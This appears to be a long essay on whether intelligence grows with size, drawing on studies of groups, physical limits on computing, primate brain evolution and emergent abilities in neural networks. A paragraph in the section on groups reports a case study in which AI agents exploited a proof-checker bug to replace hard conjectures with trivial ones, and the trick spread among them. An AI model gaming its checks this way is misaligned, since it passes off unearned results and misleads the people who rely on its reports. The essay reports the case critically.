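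Patel tests the theory against differences between living people. He says that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip are too hard. He asks whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch answers that they could if they acquired the right background ideas, unless they had serious brain defects. Patel points out that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, which suggests that hardware matters. Deutsch replies that adults might treat such twins alike because of some trait that researchers haven't identified. Patel's explanation is simpler, but it does not refute universality, because someone who needs 50 years to learn what others learn in two can still learn it in principle.

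### Groups as larger minds

People already get around the limits of a single brain by working together. Genewein and colleagues discuss "group agents", such as companies, which may have goals and beliefs that differ from those of their members. A modern research institution can solve problems that no single scholar could, partly because its members work in parallel and specialise. Genewein and colleagues note that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had had to spend his time farming or hunting.

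But members of a group have to communicate, and people communicate slowly. A company of 10,000 workers has nearly 50 million possible pairs, too many for everyone to talk to everyone else, so most large organisations use a hierarchy. If each manager oversees ten people, reads a one-page report from each and writes a one-page summary for the next level up, the head of the company reads ten pages that summarise the workers' 10,000.

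Each fact passes through three summaries on its way to the top of the company. If each summary keeps a tenth of the facts at random, one fact in a thousand gets through. The chance that two facts from different parts of the company both get through is one in a million. Good managers choose much better than chance, but they can't easily recognise a fact that matters only in combination with another they have never seen. A group can therefore store far more than any of its members and still miss a connection that a single mind of the same size would notice.

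Groups of AI agents could lose less information. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive might "talk" to every employee almost literally, reducing the need for layers of management. At 500 tokens a page, the 10,000 reports come to 5 million tokens, about five times the context window of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with that window would need one round of summaries instead of three, although it could be less accurate with so much text in its window. Copies of the same model can also directly share what they have learned by combining the changes training makes to their parameters.

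It is not clear how much working in a group adds to what each agent can do. Genewein and colleagues say that today's AI groups gain mostly from working in parallel, since their members tend to be copies of one generalist model with different instructions. They leave open whether such similar agents can benefit from each other as human specialists do.

Fast communication spreads bad ideas as well as good ones. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to punish the cheats.

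Adding members can also slow a group down. Suppose a project needs 10,000 hours of work that divides evenly among n workers, and each worker adds one hour of meetings that everyone has to attend. The project takes this many hours:

10,000 ÷ n + n

A group of 100 finishes in 200 hours, the shortest time possible. A group of 1,000 needs 1,010 hours, because each member does 10 hours of work and attends 1,000 hours of meetings. Meetings between machines can be shorter, so the best group size is larger. If each member added only a hundredth of an hour of meetings, a group of 1,000 would be best and would finish in 20 hours.

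### Distance, heat and memory traffic

A single large machine has similar problems, because its parts also need to communicate. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and no signal can go faster. A processor that runs at 3 billion cycles a second completes a cycle in the time light takes to travel 10 centimetres. A signal takes at least a microsecond, or 3,000 of those cycles, to cross a data centre 300 metres wide.

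This forces a choice between size and speed. A signal travelling at the speed of light could cross the Earth in about 43 milliseconds, so a planet-sized mind could still act as a unit several times a second, about as often as Wolfram says a human brain decides what to do next. A mind that made a billion unified decisions a second would have to be less than about 30 centimetres across. If it were larger, its distant parts would have to act on their own for a while and compare results later, much as the members of a group do.

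Heat makes a larger machine harder to keep compact. Doubling a machine's width, height and depth gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface, so each square metre has to release twice as much heat. If each square metre can release only a fixed amount of heat, a machine with 100 times as many parts must be ten times as wide, and signals take ten times as long to cross it. Better cooling helps, but pipes and pumps take up room.

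Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. Today's AI chips use very roughly a trillionth of a joule per arithmetic operation, hundreds of millions of times more. Each operation erases many bits, so the room for improvement is smaller than that ratio, though still large. Computers that avoided erasing information could in principle go below this minimum, but they would be difficult to build.

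Moving data is often a more immediate problem than processing it. For example, if a language model has 1 terabyte of parameters and uses all of them for each token, a chip that reads 8 terabytes a second from memory needs an eighth of a second per token to read them. The arithmetic takes about two operations per parameter, so a chip that does 2 × 10^15 operations a second finishes it in a thousandth of a second. Doubling the chip's arithmetic speed would therefore barely speed up the model. Engineers can spread the parameters over 100 chips that read at the same time, but the chips then have to exchange their results. Genewein and colleagues warn that, as models grow, moving data between memory and processors, or between chips, can take up most of the time and cause diminishing returns.

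### Digital advantages and their limits

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that increase with computing power. Each one also has limits, some of which they name themselves:

| Advantage | What limits it |
|---|---|
| Faster input and output | Many experiments and measurements can't go faster |
| Faster thinking | Signal delay, heat, and steps that must happen in order |
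| Larger working memory | The cost of moving and comparing what it holds |
| Ability to move to another computer | The new computer must be powerful enough to run the mind |
| Exact copies | Each copy needs hardware and repeats the original's errors |
| Direct sharing of experience | Slow connections, and experience that doesn't teach others how to act |

Deutsch writes in his essay that a mind that runs a copy of itself has to share its possessions with the copy, including its computers, so copying leaves the original with less hardware for itself.

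Some limits apply to every mind, however large. Turing proved that no computer can determine, for every program, whether it will run forever, and no measurement is perfectly precise. Genewein and colleagues also cite Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation and the Bekenstein bound on how much information a region of a given size and energy can contain. For one kilogram of matter, Bremermann's limit is about 10^50 bits a second, and the Bekenstein bound is about 10^42 bits if the matter fits in a sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres. By comparison, a human brain has about 10^14 connections. These limits mean growth must end somewhere, but engineering problems will almost certainly stop any real machine long before it reaches them.

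Genewein and colleagues say that such limits help little in predicting whether a superintelligence could, for example, "cure" ageing. A good approximation may take far less computation than a perfect solution. Chess programs beat every human player, even though no machine is likely ever to play provably perfect chess.

Genewein and colleagues judge that AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, but they are most confident of this for groups of AI systems. If each system stopped improving at about human level, developers could still run more of them, and the paper cites an estimate that the number could grow about 25-fold a year. They are less sure about making an individual system larger. In theory, the right kind of search procedure could reach any level of performance with enough computation, but every efficient system relies on built-in assumptions about its problems, and these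 can eventually hold it back however much computing power it has. Getting past that point takes new ideas about design, so the system would have to be redesigned as well as enlarged.

No known limit on minds lies near the human level. A limit there would be surprising, because the human brain runs on about 20 watts, has to fit inside a skull, and uses parts that respond about a million times more slowly than a transistor. There may still be a limit at some larger size, and growth may stop being worthwhile before a mind reaches it.

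A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains, which is about 26 doublings from one brain's 20 watts. On Altman's logarithmic view, each doubling adds the same amount of intelligence. At the same efficiency, another 26 doublings would take more than a quarter of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

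## What the growth of the human brain shows

The human brain has about three times as many neurons, or nerve cells, as a gorilla's, so the growth from apes to people took fewer than two doublings, far short of 26. Yet people write laws and build telescopes, which gorillas do not. This is the only known case in which a larger brain may have produced a new kind of thinking.

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel points out in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) that a gorilla's brain is about three times the size of a baboon's, but that this tripling did not bring a gain in ability comparable to ours. She suggests that ability may grow exponentially with the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, and that there may be a threshold. Alternatively, something besides size may have changed in our ancestors.

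### Counting neurons

Textbooks used to list 100 billion neurons in the human brain and ten times as many supporting cells. When Herculano-Houzel asked senior neuroscientists for the original source of these numbers, none could name one. MIRI's *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014) is an interview about the counting method her laboratory developed. Researchers break preserved brain tissue down into a liquid of free-floating cell nuclei. They use a stain to tell neurons from other cells, count the nuclei in small samples, and scale the counts up to the whole volume.

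The counts showed that brain size is a poor guide to the number of neurons. A rodent's neurons get bigger as its brain gains more of them, so a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy. Primate neurons stay about the same size, so the same increase makes a primate brain only 11 times as heavy. A 1.5-kilogram brain would have 12 billion neurons if it followed the rodent pattern and 93 billion if it followed the primate one. Adult men average 86 billion, which is close to the primate prediction, so Herculano-Houzel calls the human brain a "linearly scaled-up primate brain".

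This looks like expansion without redesign, but counting cells can't show how they connect, and Herculano-Houzel accepts that their arrangement may matter too. Researchers also disagree about the proportions of brain regions. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* uses figures from the early twentieth-century anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, which put the prefrontal cortex, a region that helps with planning, at nearly 30% of the neocortex in people and 17% in chimpanzees. Herculano-Houzel says modern measurements have overturned the idea that the prefrontal cortex is unusually large in people.

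Elephants have much larger brains than people but lack human abilities. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted the neurons in one African elephant's brain in *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014). It had three times as many neurons as a human brain, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Its cortex, the outer part of the brain that carries out much of our reasoning, had only a third as many neurons as a human cortex.

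| Brain | Weight | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara | 75 g | 1.6 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues conclude that cognitive ability depends on the number of neurons in the cortex. But she had earlier proposed that it depends on the number in the cortex and cerebellum combined, and elephants have three times as many of those as people do. Because researchers narrowed the hypothesis after seeing the data, it needs a new test, and whales may be evidence against it. The long-finned pilot whale has an estimated 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human number. That estimate comes from a different counting method, but if it is even roughly right, the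 number of cortical neurons can't explain human abilities by itself.

People with larger brains score only slightly higher on intelligence tests. Brain-scan studies typically find a correlation of about 0.2 to 0.3 between brain volume and test scores. At 0.25, people whose brains are larger than those of 84% of the population would score about 4 IQ points above average. Herculano-Houzel cites a study by Schoenemann and colleagues that found no significant correlation within families, though a correlation this weak is easy to miss.

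The weak correlation doesn't settle what happens between species. Brain size varies by 10% to 50% within a species and about 100,000-fold across mammals. Herculano-Houzel also warns that a bigger brain may not have more neurons than a smaller one of the same species, and in her preliminary data on rats, bigger brains did not.

### Whether more capacity was enough

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that expansion alone explains what sets human intelligence apart. In their view, genetic changes increased how much information the brain could store and pass between memory, attention and learning in a given time, and this increase led to grammar, mathematics and other human abilities. They reject what they call "silver bullet" theories, which credit human success to a single new ability such as grammar or understanding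 other minds.

Their evidence includes tasks that have little to do with grammar or social life. In one, an animal or child sees three wooden objects and finds food under the odd one out. Monkeys took 3,508 trials to reach 90% accuracy and chimpanzees 2,208, while children aged three to five took 203 and six-year-olds 96. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800 trials. The differences are large, but a five-year-old has also had years of talk and games in which to learn what "the odd one out" means.

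Memory tests show a similar gap. When baboons had to repeat a sequence of locations, they did better than chance only with three or four items, while people managed up to six. In the card game where players turn over matching pairs, chimpanzees and macaques could track fewer than four cards, while people could track twelve.

Cantlon and Piantadosi explain how such modest differences could produce new kinds of thinking. A learner that can hold only three items at a time cannot see that ABAB repeats, because neither AB nor ABA contains a repetition. They tested this with a program that looks for the shortest rule that generates a sequence, much as Solomonoff induction favours short programs. It could describe "abbabbabb" as "abb, three times". But for sequences of fewer than about four or five items, it generally found no rule shorter than the sequence, so even an ideal learner could only memorise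 them. A small increase in memory past that point would let a mind find rules and apply them to new cases.

*Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) complicates the argument because it reported that young chimpanzees remembered numerals better than human adults did. The best of them, Ayumu, saw five numerals on a touchscreen for about a fifth of a second before white squares covered them. He then touched the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. None of the nine people tested came close to his accuracy.

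However, Ayumu had practised in many sessions and was compared with people who had not practised at all. When other researchers trained two people on the task, both matched him. In a separate experiment, two university students substantially outperformed him after practice. These results weaken the case for Matsuzawa's proposal that people lost some short-term memory as language emerged.

Even if chimpanzees only equal people at remembering numerals, this is a problem for Cantlon and Piantadosi. They report that trained chimpanzees were generally within the human range with five numerals, and were 65% accurate with six, compared with 80% for people. If holding four or five items were enough to discover rules, chimpanzees should discover many more than they do. Cantlon and Piantadosi could reply that remembering five places for a moment is much easier than relating five things, and that chimpanzees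 do worse on most other memory tests. But then the number of items remembered doesn't measure the capacity they have in mind, which they admit is difficult to measure directly.

Their account of children has the same weakness. They suggest that children begin to handle rules across four items between the ages of three and five, but they also cite research that puts the ability to handle relations among four items at age 11.

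They also appeal to a theorem from computer science. If a computer's memory grows more slowly than log(log n), where n is the length of its input, it can recognise only the simplest class of patterns. For example, it can check that a string alternates between a and b, but it can't check, for runs of any length, that a run of a's is followed by an equally long run of b's. If its memory grows slightly faster, it can recognise patterns outside this class. But the theorem does not separate people from apes, because it is about how memory grows as inputs get longer, and neither a person's brain nor an ape's grows with its input. Without paper, a person also loses count if the string is long enough.

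### Relations between relations

In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that people represent the world in a way that other animals do not. If they are right, the step from apes to people was a redesign. Many animals can tell that two things look alike, but according to Penn and colleagues, only people can see that two relations are alike when the things themselves are not. For example, a child can notice that a nest is to a bird what a doghouse is to a dog. To do this, a mind has to represent a role, such as "home", separately from whatever fills it.

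Fagot and colleagues tested two baboons and two people. Each saw a display of 16 icons, either all identical or all different, and had to choose another display of the same type. Both species learned the task. Cutting the first display to two icons hardly affected the people's performance. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons were identical, but fell to chance when the icons were different.

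Penn and colleagues think the baboons were judging the amount of variety in each display. By a standard measure from information theory, 16 different icons have a variety of 4 bits, two different icons have 1 bit, and identical icons have none. Two different icons are therefore much harder to tell from an identical set than 16 different icons are. If this is right, the baboons had compressed the relation into a single quantity, a form of chunking, and could match quantities but not think about the relation "different".

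Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that young children often fail such tests too, and that chimpanzees pass more easily once they have learned a symbol for "same". It would be surprising if a symbol or a few more years of growth could make up for a missing part. Penn and colleagues had already argued that an animal can pass these tests by comparing how varied the items are, so its success does not show that it understands the relation. Wasserman's (2008) commentary on their work, *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that animals might reason better about relations if they had the early experiences that children have.

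Penn and colleagues make a good case that animals often succeed by a different method from people, but they are less convincing about the cause. A mind whose working memory is too small to hold both relations at once might also reduce each to a single quantity, so the baboons' mistakes are consistent with either a smaller working memory or a missing part.

### Learning from others

Both of these theories look for the main change inside the individual mind. *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) instead argues that human brilliance comes from communities sharing information, not from raw brainpower. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes a "cultural brain" that people share across generations. A baker doesn't have to domesticate wheat or discover yeast, because other people did so thousands of years ago.

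Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, emphasise written language, which lets people build on the knowledge of strangers. People seem to have had brains capable of writing long before it existed. According to *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs*, sequences of signs from Ice Age Europe required roughly as much information capacity as the earliest forerunner of cuneiform, which appeared some 35,000 years later. If so, people probably did not need larger brains to develop writing.

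A simple model shows how much culture can add. Suppose each generation discovers ten useful things and passes on a fraction f of everything it knows. Its total knowledge settles at:

10 ÷ (1 − f)

If half of all knowledge survives each generation, the total is 20 discoveries. If 90% survives, it is 100, and if 99% survives, it is 1,000. In every case, someone who grew up alone would know only what she had discovered herself. A species that became somewhat better at learning from others could accumulate far more knowledge, even if its members were no better at discovering things.

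Something still has to raise f, and evidence from apes living among people suggests that exposure to culture is not enough. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe a project that gave a bonobo and a child similar language training from the age of three months. Over nine months of testing, the average length of the child's utterances rose from 1.91 to 3.19 meaningful units, such as words and word endings, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than he produced and could tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put the coke in the water". But he had trouble with requests for two objects at once, such as a request to give Kelly both the peas and the sweet potatoes. This is consistent with a memory limit, though one bonobo's results can't rule out other explanations.

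The opposite experiment, raising a child without any culture, would be unethical. Penn and colleagues quote Tomasello and Rakoczy's prediction that a child who somehow grew up alone on a desert island would think much like other great apes, but they disagree with it.

Jacob Cannell, who expects progress in AI to be mostly smooth, thinks both brain size and culture contributed to human intelligence. By his rough estimate, a human brain is three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has about twice as long to train its higher regions. Together with some changes in design, this gives it perhaps ten times as much computation for learning. He accepts that this greater scale led to new abilities, but he thinks the main change was language, which transformed what there was to learn from. A chimpanzee learns from about 10^8 seconds of experience, or three years. A person learns from about 10^9 seconds,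 or 32 years, and Cannell sees that experience as a compressed version of what earlier people learned. In his view, language allowed the experience available to each mind to grow with the population instead of being limited to one lifetime.

In an online exchange, a critic asked Cannell why even larger brains should not unlock further abilities, if the growth from chimpanzee to human brains had unlocked language. Cannell answered that they would, but he expected new skills and greater knowledge, not another change in how learning scales. He does not rule out another change of that type, but he rejects the assumption that size automatically brings one. Because a species can begin to accumulate culture only once, there is good reason not to treat the step from chimpanzee to human brains as a rule about brain size, though this does not show that language was the last such change available.

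### What one case can support

Childhood changed as well. Scientific American's *Does a Newborn's Helplessness Hold the Key to Human Smarts?* describes Celeste Kidd and Steven Piantadosi's theory that helpless infants need clever parents, and that the parents' cleverness in turn makes infants more helpless. The article calls this theory hotly disputed. Cannell describes a similar loop between brains and culture, in which language made large brains more valuable and so encouraged their growth.

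If these loops are real, nobody can say what share of human ability came from each cause. In the model of knowledge above, raising f from 50% to 99% multiplies the total by 50, and doubling the rate of discovery multiplies it by 2. Together they multiply it by 100, and there is no correct way to divide that gain between them. To measure the effect of size alone, researchers would need a species whose brain had tripled while its childhood, language and culture stayed the same. The closest case is the step from baboons to gorillas, but it involved much smaller brains, so it can't rule out a threshold at larger sizes.

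Although the human brain is a single case, it shows that about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of that size, are enough for science when people can learn from one another. It is also some evidence that a modest expansion can contribute to a very large gain, which is why people use it to predict jumps in AI. But it can't show how often this happens or what another tripling would do. Another tripling would give a person about 258 billion neurons, almost exactly as many as an elephant has, though nearly all of the elephant's are in its cerebellum.

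## Whether new abilities appear suddenly as neural networks grow

Engineers can train one network design at many sizes, whereas nobody can triple the size of a human brain and leave everything else the same. A network's error in predicting text falls smoothly as it gains parameters, training data or computation. These patterns are called scaling laws.

Researchers call a model's prediction error its loss. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one in four, its loss on that token is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. A model that is certain and right has a loss of zero. The average loss over many tokens follows the Chinchilla formula, in which one term shrinks as the network grows, another shrinks as the data grow, and a third stays fixed because text can't be predicted perfectly. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being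 Similar*, fitted a version of this formula to about 200 results and got an exponent of 0.30 for data, which means that each tenfold increase in data halves the data term.

### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

Average performance across tasks can improve smoothly even when performance on some of them improves abruptly. Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such tasks in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it.

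GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short sums until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Google's LaMDA models answered maths problems better when asked to write out their reasoning, but only at 68 billion parameters.

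The size at which an ability appears varies between models. LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters to do arithmetic that GPT-3 could do with 13 billion, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to reduce the number needed.

### The scoring objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task in 0.5% of its attempts (0.9⁵⁰), and one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish it in 60.5%. If researchers score only the finished task, a gradual improvement on each step as models grow can look like a sudden new ability.

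If the loss on each step halves with every tenfold increase in size, success rises like this:

| Relative size | Accuracy on one step | Success on all 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 94.9% | 7% |
| 100 | 97.4% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 98.7% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 99.3% | 72% |

Even the last column rises over several tenfold increases in model size. The rise can look sudden when researchers have only a few models to compare. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could test had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the largest was 26 times the size of the next. Small tests also hide the start of the rise. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing every question on a 100-question test.

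"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest sizes when only a perfect answer counted, but the same answers improved smoothly with size when scored by how many tokens needed correcting. With more test questions, even the smallest model gave perfect answers more often than chance would predict.

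They also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of the claimed abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires the answer to match the correct text exactly, and the other gives full marks on a multiple-choice question only if the right option gets the highest probability. When they scored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers using the probabilities it assigned to the options, the sudden jumps in its performance disappeared.

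Under the second rule, the score on a two-option question goes from zero to full marks when the probability of the right option rises from 49% to 51%. But the average score across a test would still rise smoothly unless many questions crossed 50% at about the same model size, and the scoring rule doesn't explain why they would.

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They found that loss improved on six tasks even at sizes where the usual scores stayed flat, so both sides agree that scores can hide progress. But they added that they could not use this to predict the size at which a score would start to rise. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions another explanation, that larger models become predictably better at using examples in a prompt and following instructions, and that this general improvement looks like many separate new abilities.

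### Whether a smooth cause makes a jump less real

If installing a program takes 50 correct commands, a model that gets only 45 of them right fails to install it. Raising the model's accuracy per command from 90% to 99% raises its chance of completing the installation from about 1 in 194 to about 3 in 5. For the user, that can be a practical difference in kind, whatever caused it.

A sudden jump in ability is easier to forecast if it comes from gradual improvement on a task's individual steps, because forecasters can measure those steps in small models and estimate when the whole task will become feasible. They still need to know in advance which steps the task involves and whether errors on those steps are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the errors usually aren't independent.

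If smooth improvement in single steps fully explains the jump, the larger model is doing the same kind of work with fewer mistakes, rather than thinking in a new way. Their results show that this can happen, but researchers have to look inside the networks to find out whether it always does.

### Sudden changes inside a network

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which compare tokens in different ways. One kind, the induction head, continues patterns that have already appeared. If a story mentions "Mrs Okafor" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, the head finds the earlier "Mrs" and makes "Okafor" more likely. The induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer, which labels each token with the one before it, so the transformer needs at least two layers.

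*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how Olsson and colleagues analyzed 34 transformers in 2022. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after training on about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Before the change, the models' ability to learn from earlier text lowered their loss by less than 0.15.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested whether changes in attention cause new abilities. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each size, they had copies saved during ten training runs that began with different random parameters. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, the probability a model gave to the right number stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between one saved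 copy and the next.

The researchers then took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the leap and imposed them on the model from just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, which is strong evidence that the new patterns produced the ability. The scoring method can't explain the leap, because the researchers tracked the probability itself.

However, the sudden improvement happened during training, not as the network grew. Larger networks learned the task earlier on average. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, while some smaller networks never learned the task. Much of the remaining variation between runs was due to chance.

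In delayed generalisation, or "grokking", a network learns to solve new examples long after it has learned its training examples. In experiments that Alethea Power and colleagues published in 2022, a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters learned a form of division in which numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. It answered its training examples almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps, but took close to a million to do as well on new ones. Neel Nanda and colleagues later examined the inside of a one-layer network that had learned addition of the same wrap-around kind. They found that the general method had developed more gradually than the test score suggested, growing stronger long before the score rose, while the network still relied on memorised answers. Both networks were tiny, and neither experiment varied size, so they provide little evidence about what happens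 when a large network gets larger.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained networks of different sizes from hundreds of random starting points. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into two groups, those that had learned a general method and those that had not. The split remained when the researchers measured loss instead of perfect answers. As the networks grew, the share that succeeded mostly rose gradually.

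A developer who trains one network at each size can easily mistake this for a threshold. If 30% of small networks and 80% of large ones learn a skill, there is a 56% chance that her small network will fail and her large one will succeed. There is also a 6% chance of the reverse, which would make it look as if growth had destroyed the skill.

Zhao and colleagues found a true threshold, but in very small networks. One-layer networks added numbers of familiar lengths perfectly but never learned the general method at any width tested. When they added layers at a fixed width, successes first appeared at three layers. This is the best evidence here that expansion alone can make a new method available to a network, and it fits the formal limits on shallow networks.

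The same researchers looked for the effect in real language models by resetting part of a network and retraining it from 80 random starting points. When exam questions made up 10% of the training mix, some models with 0.5 billion parameters scored near 0% on MMLU and the rest scored 25% or more. All the models with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25% or above. But guessing gives 25%, so the split mostly reflects whether a model had learned to answer in the right format.

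Sudden learning and smooth scaling laws are compatible. If training consisted of 10,000 sudden leaps at different times, each lowering the loss by the same small amount, the overall curve would look smooth. Baherwani and colleagues studied a small network that had to learn 16 separate rules, and saw its loss fall in visible steps as it learned one rule after another. Nobody has shown that the loss of a large language model consists mainly of such leaps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

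### What larger networks do with their extra layers

If bigger networks think in new ways, their additional layers should do something that smaller networks can't. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared two Qwen 2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers, the other with 14 billion parameters and 48 layers. They fitted simple formulas that predicted the larger network's activations at each layer from those of the smaller one. Layers matched best at the same relative position, such as halfway through each network. If the larger network had used its final 20 layers for new work, the smaller one should have predicted those layers badly. The larger network seemed to spread the same computation over more and smaller steps.

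In Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model, they found that the second half of the layers mostly adjusted the prediction of the next token. Skipping those layers for earlier tokens had little effect on later ones. The model also did not use deeper layers for harder maths problems or for questions that took more steps to answer.

The comparison could miss an important new computation if that computation accounts for only a little of the variation in a network's activations. The workspace patterns in Claude, for example, account for little of the variation but matter a great deal for two-step questions.

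*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended the work to Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. By one measure, nearly all of them switched from building new features to refining existing ones between 55% and 75% of the way through their layers. Models trained to reason at length switched at about the same point as the others, so Hu and colleagues attribute their better reasoning to longer output rather than deeper computation for each token. They warn that some of their measures are unstable.

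Liu and colleagues separated the effects of depth and width on the loss, and found that the part due to limited depth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Error falls the same way when people average independent guesses at a pumpkin's weight. The expected squared error of the average of 20 guesses is half that of the average of 10. They conclude that most middle layers probably do similar jobs and cancel out one another's errors. If so, adding layers would make the network more precise without deepening its concepts.

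*The Depth Delusion* (2026) goes further and claims that beyond a certain depth, extra layers make a model worse. That depth grows only as width to the power of 0.44, so doubling the width raises it by about 36%. The tests covered models of up to about 7 billion parameters, so the claim that GPT-3 is several times too deep extrapolates well beyond them. The paper's findings also fit poorly with a comparison of 132 models by Csordás and colleagues, in which deeper models generally scored higher even after allowing for other differences in scale.

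Differences in training may explain why these results seem to conflict with the cup problem, where extra layers helped far more than extra width. The networks in the cup problem practised only a task that required many successive combinations, whereas predicting a single token of ordinary text seldom requires a long chain of reasoning. When Csordás and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on maths alone, the networks did use more layers for later steps. A larger architecture allows deeper computation, but whether a network uses that capacity depends on its training.

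### Growing a design or changing it

The strongest case for enlarging a network rather than redesigning it comes from Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In 2020, the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on it. GPT-3's developers suspected the architecture, since the model reads text in only one direction, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, as Wei and colleagues recount. PaLM had 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3, and used about eight times as much computation in training.

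A different design can also give smaller models an ability that otherwise appears only in larger ones. One method of training models to follow instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and helped only at around 100 billion. Other researchers soon got similar behaviour from smaller models that had a separate part for reading the input.

Tests of new designs give mixed results. Csordás and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with MoEUT, which reuses the same layers, using models with 244 million parameters. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, MoEUT scored 63% and the transformer 48%. When both also had to learn to predict the questions, MoEUT scored 36% and the transformer 41%.

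Baherwani and colleagues found a larger advantage for MLP-Mixer, which combines tokens through learned weights instead of comparing them. It was about ten times better than a transformer at learning which digits mattered in a set of hidden parity rules. But the task suits MLP-Mixer because the same positions matter in every example.

The transformer was itself a redesign. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as transformers did, but their predictions stopped improving after about 100 tokens, while transformers' predictions kept improving further into the passage. Making the LSTMs larger did not close the gap. This is reasonable evidence that the redesign added an ability that growth alone had not. It also brought weaknesses, since an LSTM could track five cups through 1,000 rearrangements far better than a looped transformer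 could.

The transformer also succeeded partly because it made networks easier to enlarge. It can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits modern chips, whereas an LSTM has to process them in order. The main benefit of a redesign can therefore be that it allows a network to grow.

Trained reasoning is another candidate for a new kind of thinking, and it required no new components, since DeepSeek-R1 gained its advantage over DeepSeek-V3 through training alone. Developers have since trained networks with as few as 1.5 billion parameters to reason at length. Nobody knows how large a network would have to be to match these small networks on long problems without writing out its reasoning, and for some problems, probably no fixed number of layers would be enough.

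### Whether one architecture can become every architecture

In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026) argues that making a network larger can't replace giving it different kinds of parts. Regions of the human cortex differ in their layers and cell types, and Seol thinks they need these differences to do different jobs. A transformer repeats one block throughout. In his view it resembles the hippocampus, a part of the brain that links memories, so enlarging it would produce a giant hippocampus rather than a whole brain. The usual counterexample is mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks. Seol rejects it because the subnetworks all have the same structure.

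His best evidence is the convolutional network, an image-recognition design that assumes nearby pixels belong together. It needed far less data than later designs. But transformers also learned to recognise images, so the specialised structure reduced the data needed but did not provide an ability that the general one could never acquire.

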